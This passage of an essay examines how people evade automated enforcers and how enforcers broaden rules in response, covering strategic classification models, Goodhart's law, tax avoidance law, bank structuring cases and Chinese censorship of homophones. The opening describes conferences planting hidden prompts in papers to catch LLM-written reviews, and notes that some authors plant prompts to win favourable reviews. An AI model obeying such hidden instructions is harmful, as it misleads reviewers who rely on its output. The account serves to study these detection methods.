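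The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, and checked each by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false flag at 0.0001. Their test is a much stronger basis for an accusation than the score that led to Ailsa Ostovitz losing marks, because it relies on two planted phrases rather than on style.

ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because of these reviews. In total, 506 people wrote the flagged reviews. ICML first said that all of them were "reciprocal reviewers", whom a paper's authors put forward to review other submissions in return. On 26 March, it corrected this to say that only 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The 497 rejected papers were theirs, so some presumably represented more than one paper. ICML had no paper to reject for the other 108, but it deleted their flagged reviews.

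Agarwal and colleagues say that the test's method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and wasn't difficult to get round. A reviewer could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out, and some models ignored the instruction. The test therefore caught mainly reviewers who pasted a paper into a model and copied out the answer without much care. The 1 percent is a minimum, and nobody knows how many reviewers broke the rule more carefully.

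NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers later the same year to catch reviewers who uploaded them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers noticed. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found one after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed that the authors had planted it to get a favourable review, as some authors have done, and rejected the paper. He withdrew the accusation after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit. Evaders correct their theories about an enforcer in much the same way, by comparing cases and drawing on other people's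 experience.

Auer thinks that setting traps for reviewers damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, told The Transmitter that researchers had overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews. ICML reviewers had each agreed to the ban, which makes it harder for them to complain that the organisers checked. But Auer rejected a paper whose authors had done nothing wrong, and his mistake could have kept it out of the conference. The NeurIPS committee says it can't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. It tells reviewers who report a prompt not to penalise the paper, but it can't correct a reviewer who finds one, blames the authors and doesn't report it.

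## Why evasion and interpretation drive each other

Secrecy and random checks are meant to stop people from adapting to an enforcer. An operator can instead assume that people will adapt, and choose a rule that still works after they do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. Later work on the game shows that an operator who plans for evasion usually makes things harder for people who comply.

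### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues begin with the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a program trained on past pupils might favour applicants whose parents own a lot of books. But books are cheap, so parents who knew about the rule could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

In the game, the operator moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which accepts or rejects each person on the basis of visible features *x*. Each person then decides whether to change those features, at a cost *c*. Someone whom the rule already accepts does nothing. Someone whom it would reject looks for the cheapest change that would get them accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth to them. If Δ(*x*) stands for the features a person ends up presenting and *h*(*x*) for the truth about them, the operator wants to maximise

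P[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))],

the probability that the rule judges a person correctly after they have adapted. The truth depends on the original features, so a family with an attic full of unread books still counts as a family without books.

Hardt and colleagues assume that the operator knows what each change costs and that everyone else knows the rule. Under these assumptions, they found an efficient way to get very close to the best possible rule for one natural class of costs, which includes the price of books. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their approach also beat a standard classifier on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimate of their costs was only roughly right.

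### A filter with one line

Suppose such an operator filters posts on a platform where harm ranges from 0 to 10, with every value equally common, and the norm forbids anything above 6. The filter removes each post that looks more harmful than a threshold the operator chooses. Authors can reword a post to make it look up to 2 points less harmful without changing what readers take from it.

If the operator draws the line at 6, where the norm draws it, an author can make a post with a harm of 7.5 look like 5.5. Every violation up to 8 gets through, which is half of all violations and 20 percent of all posts. If the operator moves the line down to 4, the filter catches every violation, because even the mildest can't get under it. But a third of lawful authors, those whose posts lie between 4 and 6, now have to disguise something that the norm allows, such as by making a post with a harm of 5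 look like 4.

Suppose an author gains 6 units from getting a post through and loses 3 units for each point of disguise. No author would then disguise a post by more than 2 points, because the loss would exceed the gain.

| Line | Violations that pass, as a share of all posts | Lawful authors who must disguise | Average cost to lawful authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | none | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | one in six | 0.25 |
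| 4 | 0% | one in three | 1 |

Each step down the table stops the same number of violations, but the second burdens lawful authors three times as much as the first, because more of them have to disguise their posts and those already doing so have to disguise them more. Lowering the line below 4 gains the operator nothing, because no violations are left to catch and lawful posts close to 6 can no longer get under it.

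More generally, if the norm forbids harm above *n* and authors can disguise *d* points of harm, the most accurate line is at *n* − *d*, and *d*/*n* of lawful authors have to disguise their posts. When *n* is 6 and authors learn to disguise 3 points, the line moves to 3 and half of lawful authors have to disguise their posts. If they learn to disguise 6 points, the line moves to 0 and all lawful authors have to.

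Authors can disguise more when disguise takes less effort, for example because a chatbot does the rewording. If the effort for each point of disguise falls from 3 units to 2, authors can manage 3 points, and if it falls to 1, they can manage 6. If the operator keeps moving the line to the most accurate place, lawful authors' average effort rises from 1 unit to 1.5 and then to 3, even though each point takes less, because they need so much more disguise.

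The example so far assumes that lawful authors know about the line and adapt to it, but many will not, like the nurse who wrote about fentanyl. If only violators disguise their posts, the filter wrongly passes 20 percent of posts when the line is at 6 and wrongly blocks 20 percent when it is at 4. For any line in between, the two kinds of error still add up to 20 percent. At 5, for instance, the filter wrongly passes 10 percent and blocks 10 percent that it should pass.

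The trade-off is worse on a real platform, where lawful posts far outnumber violations. If there were ten lawful posts between 4 and 6 for every violation between 6 and 8, the operator would block ten lawful posts for each extra violation it caught. Broadening (widening an enforcer's reading of a rule) therefore works best when the people it wrongly affects are as good at evasion as the people it is meant to catch.

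### The burden on people who comply

The last column of the table is an example of what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call social burden. They define it as

*B*(*f*) = E[the lowest cost at which a person can get *f* to accept them | the person deserves acceptance].

The burden is the effort a deserving person would have to make to be accepted, whether or not they make it, so a lawful author who gives up and deletes the post still adds to it.

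Milli and colleagues consider institutions such as lenders, which accept people who seem likely enough to repay. A lender guards against gaming by raising its threshold, whereas a filter's operator lowers the threshold. The researchers start with the threshold that would be most accurate if nobody adapted. They prove that any threshold more accurate than this one once people adapt also imposes a higher social burden.

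Suppose the filter's line is at 6. Raising it would only let more violations through, so an operator who wants greater accuracy has to lower it. Lowering it never makes acceptance easier for anyone, because any disguise that gets a post under the new line would also have got it under the old one. If lowering the line changes the filter's accuracy at all, it also makes acceptance harder for some lawful authors.

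The proof assumes that looking worse takes no effort, that looking better takes more effort the further a person has to go, and that adapting to the rule never changes what a person is really like. Milli and colleagues accept that a stricter rule might be worth the extra burden on everyone else if it led some people to become better borrowers.

Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. An aid organisation that uses software to decide who gets help after a disaster has to avoid wasting supplies on people who game it, but people in real need may find it very hard to change how they appear. An institution could also raise its threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how a system works. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book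 recommendations.

The burden also falls unevenly. One group may have to pay more than another to make the same change. If its costs are *κ* times as high and the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in burden is

(*κ* − 1) × the burden on the group with lower costs,

which grows whenever the institution becomes stricter. Suppose that some of the platform's authors write in a second language, and that each point of disguise costs them 6 units instead of 3. With the line at 4, their burden is 2 units, while that of other lawful authors is 1. They can also afford only one point of disguise, so they lose their lawful posts between 5 and 6, which other authors manage to save.

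A group can also be at a disadvantage because its deserving members look less deserving. Milli and colleagues give the example of a program that screens job applications and treats grammatical mistakes as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who are not native speakers also make such mistakes, so they start further from the threshold. People who write in a dialect face the same disadvantage if a hate-speech classifier gives their harmless posts high scores.

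To see whether this happens in lending, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically require a 58 on that scale for a loan at the prime rate. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Milli and colleagues assumed that raising a score by one point was equally hard for everyone, and found that the difference in burden between the two groups grew as the threshold rose. It grew faster when they assumed that raising a score was harder for Black borrowers, which they thought plausible because of the gap in wages. The scores are real data, but the study assumed how hard they were to raise and didn't measure how much anyone gamed them.

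### Moving the line or holding it

An operator who dislikes this burden can leave the line at 6. Before authors learn about the filter, it removes every violation, which is 40 percent of posts. It removes 20 percent when authors can disguise 2 points, and none when they can disguise 4. If the operator measures violations by counting what the filter catches, the count will fall by half and then to zero. But authors are still writing posts as harmful as before, and readers now see the ones the filter used to remove.

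When evasion improves, the operator can therefore move the line or hold it. Moving it stops violations but raises the burden on lawful authors. Holding it spares those authors, but the record improves while the harm doesn't decrease. A compromise, such as a line at 5, brings some of each problem. The operator can't avoid both problems with this filter, because a lawful post at 5 and a disguised violation at 7 can look exactly the same.

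All of this depends on disguise leaving the harm unchanged, which makes the disguise gaming in Miller and colleagues' sense. In *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025) instead assume that users exaggerate what they would otherwise have written, to attract attention by joining a harmful trend. For example, someone whose honest opinion would rate 5 might be tempted to write a post that rates 7. If the filter's line is at 6, they stop at 6, and the published post is milder than the one they were tempted to write. Ahmadi and colleagues measure distortion as the squared distance between the post and what its author originally meant, so the filter reduces it from 4 to 1.

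In this model, a stricter filter can bring people closer to saying what they think. As the filter's threshold falls, this benefit grows and then shrinks, while the filter removes more and more posts. Ahmadi and colleagues want platforms to cap the share of posts they remove and minimize distortion within that cap. Finding the best such filter is computationally intractable in general, even among simple linear filters, so they propose ways to approximate it. Whether a broader filter helps thus depends on what people change, since the operator wants users to tone down an insult, not respell it.

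### Which version of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- **Regressional:** the measure is imperfect, so anyone who selects for it also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** the measure works in ordinary cases, but selection leads to extreme ones, where it no longer works.
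- **Causal:** the person using the measure interferes with it, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** other people, with goals of their own, break the connection between the measure and what it is supposed to measure.

Evasion is adversarial and resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras to kill. They could collect the reward without reducing the number of live snakes. Similarly, a filter gives people a reason to lower their posts' scores, which they can do by changing the wording without making the posts less harmful.

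Regressional and extremal errors occur too. The filter that removes the nurse's post makes a regressional error, because the word "fentanyl" was an imperfect sign of drug dealing before anyone tried to evade the filter. A classifier is likely to make an extremal error when evaders switch to emoji codes unlike anything in its training data.

The distinction affects what an operator can do. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional kind as apparently the easiest to beat, because someone who knows how unreliable a measure is can correct for it statistically. But drug dealers who adapt to the filter make any such correction out of date. If the operator learns that half the posts with a certain code word are harmless and adjusts the scores, dealers can then adapt to the new scores. A better measure helps against dealers only if it is harder to fake.

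### When the line stops moving

An operator who can predict how authors will respond moves the line straight to 4. Most operators instead retrain their systems on what people have posted, which can leave the line somewhere other than 4.

Suppose the line starts at 6 and reviewers can see how harmful a post really is. Authors disguise their posts no more than they need to, so posts with a real harm of 6 to 8 pile up at an apparent 6. Reviewers find that all of them are violations, so the operator lowers the line to 5.9. Authors adjust, and the new pile contains posts from 5.9 to 7.9. Nearly all of these are still violations, so the operator lowers the line again. After ten rounds the line is at 5, and the pile contains posts from 5 to 7. Half of these are lawful, so removing them all would do as much harm as good, and the operator stops. If it considers a missed violation three times as bad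 as a wrongful removal, it continues to 4.5.

This operator never reaches 4, because it judges each change by current posts and doesn't foresee that lawful authors would adapt again. It stops at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour while the other's stays the same. Milli and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, these equilibria form a range, and the strictest threshold in it is the most accurate. In the example, the range is from 4 to 5. An operator who reacts may therefore settle on a less accurate rule than one who predicts how authors will adapt, but the burden at 5 is only a quarter of the burden at 4. Milli and colleagues see this lower burden as a reason to prefer the less strict equilibria.

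Whether retraining settles at all depends on how strongly people respond to it. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining reaches such a model if

*ρ* = *Lβ*/*α* < 1.

*L* measures how far people's behaviour shifts when the model changes, and *α* and *β* describe the curve that training uses to measure error. In the simplest case *α* and *β* are equal, so only *L* matters. If each correction provokes a response half its size, the corrections shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and soon become negligible. If each provokes a response 1.2 times its size, the corrections can grow from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44.

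Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when *ρ* is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games generally, a problem nobody expects to solve efficiently. Whether this result applies to the original game of Hardt and colleagues is still unknown. But Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that in that game it is hard to find even a rule that the operator couldn't improve by changing its decision about a single kind of case.

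The condition *ρ* < 1 also requires people to respond gradually, and they often don't. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a simple example that never settles. It could describe a filter that estimates what share of the posts with a code word are violations, and blocks the word if the estimate is above one half. When the filter blocks the word, dealers abandon it, so the next estimate is 0 and the filter allows it again. The dealers return, and if nobody else uses the word, the next estimate is 1. An operator who retrains only on the latest data will alternate between blocking and allowing the word forever.

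Farina and Perdomo show that some common training methods avoid such swings, however people respond. If the operator in the example trains on all past rounds instead of only the latest, its estimates after the first round are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. No single model is stable here, but a random mixture of the models trained along the way approaches stability, in the sense that no fixed model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The filter is still ineffective, because it blocks the word in about half the rounds and dealers use the word in the others.

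Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong responses. He considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them longer. Suppose a video's quality earns it 1 minute of viewing, and each predicted minute adds 2 more. Starting from 0, retraining produces predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, and they keep growing. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 5, the predictions become 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312 minutes, and approach one third. This is far too low as a forecast, but it is proportional to the video's quality, so the platform still ranks videos correctly.

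Hardt proves that a large enough penalty can control this kind of influence, however strong, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Evasion probably fits the theory less well than video viewing does. When people disguise their posts, wording that used to indicate a harmless post starts to indicate a harmful one, which changes the connection the model needs to learn. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the stable models worth finding.

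Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, study many lenders and borrowers who adapt to one another over time. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Good applicants can do nothing or pay to look even better, while bad applicants can fake their details cheaply or pay more to improve. In each group, strategies that do better than average spread. When moderate lenders can't detect faking, the system ends in one of two states:

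- All lenders are strict, and every good applicant pays to meet their demands.
- All lenders are moderate, and every bad applicant gets a loan by faking.

These correspond to moving the line and holding it. The first can always occur. The second is stable only if the share of good applicants is greater than

*λ*/(*λ* + *ρ*),

where *λ* is what a lender loses on a bad loan and *ρ* (unrelated to the *ρ* above) is what it gains on a good one. If a bad loan costs 50 and a good one earns 10, more than 83 percent of applicants have to be good. If a good loan earns 20, 71 percent is enough. Lenders can tolerate faking when it is rare or when honest customers are very profitable, and the same is presumably true of platforms.

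In this model, retraining faster can leave lenders less protected. With 85 percent good applicants and a gain of 20, the moderate state followed from 30 percent of the starting points that Couto and colleagues tried. That share rose to 52 percent when lenders adapted five times as fast as applicants. This is probably because a strict lender loses good applicants who haven't yet adapted to it. Fast lenders respond to the loss by becoming moderate before those applicants change their behaviour, and are then stuck with the fakers. Couto and colleagues note that earlier research with a single decision-maker found that faster updating reduced the risk for both sides, so the effect may depend on having many lenders.

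The model's outcome is much better if moderate lenders can recognise faked applications. In that case, 96 percent of starting points led to moderate lenders, good applicants who did nothing extra to qualify, and bad applicants who improved. Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection unrealistic, so they also tried letting strict lenders explain to rejected applicants how to qualify. From most starting points, bad applicants then improved, but good ones still had to do more to satisfy the strict lenders. From others, the system cycled. As moderate lenders became more common, more bad applicants faked their details, which made strictness profitable again. Stricter lending pushed those applicants back towards improving, but it also turned away good applicants, so lenders relaxed and the faking returned.

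## Broader and broader interpretation

An operator who wants to catch more evaders can lower a threshold or broaden what the enforcer looks for. Broadening tends to happen in four steps. The operator adds forbidden items, then considers context, then tries to infer what people intend, and finally forbids evasion itself.

Suppose the platform that bans drug sales learns that "got the blues in, message me" advertises fentanyl pills. It adds "blues" to its word list, which removes the dealer's post but also posts by blues musicians and people who feel sad. To spare them, it changes the filter to remove "blues" only near a phrase such as "message me". But a second-hand record shop might write the same sentence as the dealer, so the platform uses a model to estimate, from the account's history and followers, whether the author means to sell drugs. Dealers respond with new accounts and codes, so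 the platform finally forbids any wording meant to hide a post's meaning from moderation.

Each step makes it harder to evade the filter by swapping one word for another. But it also makes it harder for honest users to predict what the filter will remove, because more depends on a guess about them. Once coded wording itself is banned, the platform no longer needs to show that a post is harmful. Tanaya Narendra's "seggs" would break the rule even if the platform allowed everything she taught about sex.

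Lawmakers have broadened norms in similar ways, and their attempts are easier to follow because they publish the wording.

### The orphan subsidiary

A company can make its accounts look better by moving debts into another company it controls. British law tried to prevent this by requiring a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board.

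Firms got round both tests with what McBarnet calls an orphan subsidiary. In a simple version, A held all of B's ordinary shares and A's bank held an equal amount of preference shares, so A had exactly half the capital. A and the bank each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. With three directors on each side, A had six of the nine votes.

The authorities had unintentionally encouraged this. In 1981 they successfully prosecuted the directors of a company called Argyll for including in its accounts a company it had not yet fully acquired. The directors had argued that they effectively controlled it. The Department of Trade then stressed that firms had to follow the legal definitions strictly. Firms with orphan subsidiaries could now argue that the law required them to leave these companies out of their accounts.

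Parliament replaced the definition in 1989. Under the new one, a company had to include another in its accounts if it held a "participating interest" in that company and actually exercised control over it. Lawmakers refused to define these terms further because they didn't want to give advisers more wording to exploit. Advisers still found a way around the definition. Two companies would set up a joint venture, take half each, and claim that neither actually exercised control, so the venture stayed out of both sets of accounts. This became known as the deadlocked joint venture.

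The broader definition may still have made evasion harder, though it did not stop it. A firm with an orphan subsidiary kept control and needed only a cooperative bank, while a firm in a deadlocked joint venture had to find a partner and, at least on paper, share control with it.

### General anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities in many countries can go further and use a general anti-avoidance rule to disregard a scheme that complies with every specific rule but defeats the purpose of tax law. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach …* (Prebble and Prebble, 2010) explains how such rules work and whether governments can justify them.

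New Zealand's Income Tax Act 1976 made an arrangement void for tax purposes if tax avoidance was one of its purposes or effects and was more than "merely incidental". Under many modern versions of this kind of rule, officials can also work out what the taxpayer would have owed on an ordinary transaction and charge that. Germany's rule applies when a taxpayer chooses an inappropriate legal form and gains a tax advantage that the law does not provide for, unless they can show relevant non-tax reasons for the choice.

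Without such a rule, British officials lost a tax case in 1988. The tax applied to a land sale only if the development value in the sale exceeded £50,000. The Bowater group wanted to sell land to a company called Milton Pipes for more than £250,000. It first sold one-fifth shares to five companies in the group for £36,000 each. Each company then sold its share to Milton Pipes for £52,000, a gain of only £16,000. The House of Lords treated the sales as genuine, and Bowater escaped the tax. Under a rule like New Zealand's, officials could have argued that this was a single sale.

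It is hard to separate avoidance from ordinary tax planning. Someone who gives money to charity and deducts the gift has also reduced their tax, and a literal reading of New Zealand's rule might treat that as avoidance. In a New Zealand case, the British judge Lord Templeman suggested that taxpayers avoid tax when they claim a reduction without bearing the loss or expense that is supposed to entitle them to it. By this test the donor is not avoiding tax, because the gift leaves them poorer. The company in the case, Challenge Corporation, had bought another company that had already lost heavily, and set those losses against its own profits. It had followed the letter of the rules on losses but had not suffered any loss itself.

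Supporters of general rules start from Weisbach's point that taxpayers can invent transactions faster than lawmakers can foresee them. Prebble and Prebble add that avoidance is unfair to people with the same income who pay in full, and that it diverts money into bad investments. In another New Zealand case, film investors claimed deductions for costs that the promoters had inflated. They might write off $2,000 for a film that had really cost $1,000, so a film that nobody would otherwise have backed could become worthwhile.

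The main objection comes from the rule of law, the principle that people should live under known rules and not under the discretion of officials. People need to know what the law requires to plan their lives, but lawmakers adopt general anti-avoidance rules because they can't say in advance what those rules will cover. Every law has a penumbra in Hart's sense, but Prebble and Prebble concede that general anti-avoidance rules are arguably all penumbra. They compare these rules to a 1935 decree in which the Free City of Danzig, following Nazi Germany, made it a crime to do anything that deserved punishment according to "sound popular feeling".

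They nevertheless defend the tax rules. A taxpayer who loses usually has to pay the tax and perhaps a penalty, while a criminal defendant may go to prison, so certainty matters less in tax law. Most people caught by a general rule also know that their tax planning was aggressive. Friedrich Hayek would have answered that the rule of law is valuable because governments keep to it even when inconvenient. Prebble and Prebble reply that tax avoiders take advantage of the law's formality, and with it the rule of law itself, so a government may justifiably respond with a less formal rule.

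Critics also say that general rules deter businesses from legitimate transactions. One of the Prebbles often asked tax professionals for examples and received none. This is meaningful evidence, since tax advisers have good reason to complain about a rule that costs their clients money. But it came from informal questions at meetings, and a business that drops a plan out of caution leaves no case for a lawyer to cite.

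The effect of a broad rule also depends on the judges who apply it. When Sir Garfield Barwick was Australia's chief justice, the tax authority seldom won under the country's general rule because Barwick thought Parliament had to state tax obligations clearly. In one case, a university student bought an interest in a farming trust that paid one dollar a year. The court let him average his income over several years, as farmers could, which spread his later salary over his student years. Parliament responded in 1981 with a much longer rule.

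Britain relied on a doctrine its judges had developed until it passed a statutory rule in 2013. The panel that called payment in gold bullion "abnormal" in 2017 gives opinions on whether schemes fall under that rule.

### Why officials hold back

Broad powers do less than their wording suggests if officials don't use them. McBarnet studied Britain's Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began policing company accounts in 1991. The panel could require accounts to give "a true and fair view" even when they complied with every specific rule, and it announced that it would do so. By 2001 it had never used this power against creative compliance. A separate accounting standard requires firms to report the substance of their transactions, and the panel had used it only once, against a small company.

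Officials were cautious partly because a judge might rule against them and encourage other firms to try the same thing. "A daft judge can kill a standard," one regulator told McBarnet and her colleague Christopher Whelan. Even a win could help avoiders. In the Ramsay case of the early 1980s, British judges disregarded an artificial loss created by a series of transactions. They remarked that the transactions were over by lunch and had no business purpose. Advisers then designed schemes that took longer and wrote a business purpose into the minutes. The tax authority told its inspectors to get central approval before relying on the ruling, so that it would not have to defend the new doctrine in a weak case.

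Some officials also thought their powers were too large. The panel's chairman called them "draconian". McBarnet points out that a power officials never use can still deter people, like the Wizard of Oz behind his curtain, but it stops deterring them if they conclude that officials themselves doubt it.

Guidance also weakens broad norms. Firms understandably ask how a general principle applies to them. Officials answer with examples and rulings, and advisers treat the answers as new rules to work around. Advisers can even read an official's failure to object as permission. The standard on reporting substance took nine years to complete, partly because critics called it vague, and by then it included detailed examples.

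McBarnet concludes that broader law can't solve the problem alone, because advisers can treat a principle, like a rule, as material to work on. Attitudes would also have to change, so that taxpayers and their advisers see the law as legitimate policy and judge compliance by its spirit. She admits that this is difficult, especially where people reject the policy itself.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite was more hopeful about principles. In *Rules and Principles* (2002), he argued that precise rules give more certainty when conduct is simple, stable and of little economic importance, but that principles can give more when it is complex, changing and economically important. A large collection of precise rules can produce unpredictable results, because nobody can apply all of them and each leaves gaps that people can exploit. His research on nursing homes supports this. Australian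 inspectors, who had 31 broad standards to check, such as whether a home was homelike, agreed with one another more often than American inspectors, who had more than 500 federal standards.

Braithwaite proposes making the principle binding and the detailed rules only illustrative. A firm that copies an official example could then still lose if its scheme defeats the principle, which answers McBarnet's worry about guidance. But he thought principles work best when regulators and the people they regulate talk often enough to develop a shared understanding of them. A nursing home inspector can talk with the staff in this way, but a platform with billions of users can't do so with each of them.

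### Banning evasion itself

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law meant to help the authorities detect crime, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Customers could avoid a report by making several smaller transactions, a practice known as structuring. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to structure a transaction to evade the report.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned Waldemar Ratzlaf, who had lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno, Nevada. He returned to the casino a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that it would have to report the payment. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. A jury convicted him of structuring.

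The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The law punished people who broke it "willfully", and the majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that people also split payments for innocent or fairly harmless reasons. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, or someone might fear that a report would attract burglars. In 1873 the court had found nothing illegal in paying a $20 debt with two $10 cheques to escape a two-cent duty. The dissenters replied that someone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a report knows the law regulates such transactions, and has fair warning.

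Congress sided with the dissenters. In September 1994 it removed the word "willfully" from the offence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that a person meant to evade the report. They don't have to show that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from crime.

The offence now comes close to a ban on evasion itself, but a bank record doesn't show why someone made a deposit. A shop that deposits its cash whenever the till holds about $9,000 produces the same record as a shop that is avoiding reports.

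The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforced the ban between 2012 and 2015. The resulting report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), found that agents relied mainly on patterns of transactions to justify seizing money and mostly interviewed the owners afterwards. In 43 of the 54 investigations where owners gave realistic explanations, the inspectors found no evidence that agents had considered them.

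The ABA Banking Journal (2017) reports that in 83 percent of the investigations in the sample, the money was lawful and no tax law was broken. Only 9.4 percent involved illegal activity or money from an illegal source. Owners forfeited $17.1 million in the 231 lawful cases. Some of them had probably meant to avoid a report, so the seizures were not necessarily mistakes under the law. The head of IRS criminal investigations defended the agency by noting that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*.

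But Congress wanted the reports in order to find criminals, and the IRS was using the ban on evading them mostly against people who had committed no other offence. In October 2014 the IRS said it would stop seizing lawful money over structuring alone, except in special circumstances. Congress had not changed the offence, but the number of investigations that led to civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in the next.

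### Puns and homophones in China

Chinese regulators have moved towards banning evasion in online speech. Many Mandarin words sound alike but have different characters, so users can easily replace a sensitive word with a harmless one. In July 2022 the social media platform Weibo said it would act against homophones and deliberate misspellings used to get round its controls. One user replied that Weibo wouldn't let people post the words if they spelled them correctly, and another asked whether it wanted posts in Morse code, according to the South China Morning Post's *Weibo vows to regulate homonyms, ‘misspelt’ words*.

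In October 2024 China's internet regulator and education ministry announced a national campaign against distortions of the sound, form and meaning of words, newly invented slang and the misuse of "ambiguous expressions" (Jiang, 2024, *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online*). The stated aim was to protect children. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, urged platforms not to let "obviously ambiguous" new words spread unchecked.

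The Taipei Times (2024) reports that state media suggested the campaign would cover even harmless jokes. The example given was *yunuwugua*, literally "rainy girl without melons", which people write because it sounds like the phrase for "it's none of your business". A ban on obscurity also means that the censor only has to show that a writer was obscure, not prove what he meant. Strauss's historian could hide behind dull prose because the censor did have to prove his meaning.

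More recent campaigns specify a harm as well as a type of wording. A June 2026 notice on account names and profiles targets people who use homophones, obscure words or emojis to mock or insult others, according to 新京报's *中央网信办：即日起，开展为期3个月的“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动* (2026). The following month, regulators announced a campaign to protect minors that covers coded terms for selling e-cigarettes, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI惡搞動畫、盲盒抽卡、網紅兒童都納管 陸啟動未成年人網路保護行動*. Someone who used *yunuwugua* as a joke would have less to fear from these rules than from the 2024 wording. But regulators are still pursuing new codes. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the authorities in Beijing told platforms to improve their systems to detect new variants of banned material.

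The language campaigns are part of a much larger programme called "Clear and Bright". In an article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*, an official reports that the programme removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts from 2021 to 2025. The totals cover every kind of content the authorities consider illegal or undesirable, and don't show how many removals were mistakes.

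### Enforcers without an official's caution

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that people did most of this work in the early days of China's internet, but that platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI tools as the volume of posts grew. Automation removes some of the restraints that McBarnet observed. An official has to choose which cases are worth the time and may have to defend them in court. Software can apply a broad norm to every case at almost no extra cost, regardless of how a judge might rule.

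Even a fairly accurate system can then do a lot of damage. Suppose a bank monitors a million business accounts and 1,000 of them belong to money launderers. A program that correctly flags 90 percent of the launderers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will flag 900 launderers and 9,990 honest businesses, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If the program freezes every flagged account, it will freeze all 9,990 honest businesses, whereas a team that can investigate only 200 cases a year will look for the clearest ones and leave most of the honest businesses alone.

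A broad rule also works differently when software applies it. A tax official who uses a general anti-avoidance rule can ask why a company chose an odd arrangement, and Germany's rule expressly lets the taxpayer answer. A program that has to find "ambiguous expressions" needs something it can measure, such as how rare a phrase is or how closely it sounds like a banned one. New slang, dialect and poetry can have these features, so the program may treat language as suspicious because it is unfamiliar.

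Evaders also spend less time unsure of what a vague norm allows when software enforces it. McBarnet's advisers had to wait for a ruling or an official's answer before they could turn a principle into a rule. Platform users can instead probe the software to find wording it accepts, even while the official norm stays vague.

Operators can restore some caution by letting software select cases but requiring a person to decide them, as the organisers of the machine-learning conference did with suspicious reviews. They can also hear an explanation before they impose a sanction, which the IRS agents mostly failed to do. Both safeguards take time, and saving time is usually why operators automate.

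### Wrongful blocking and chilled speech

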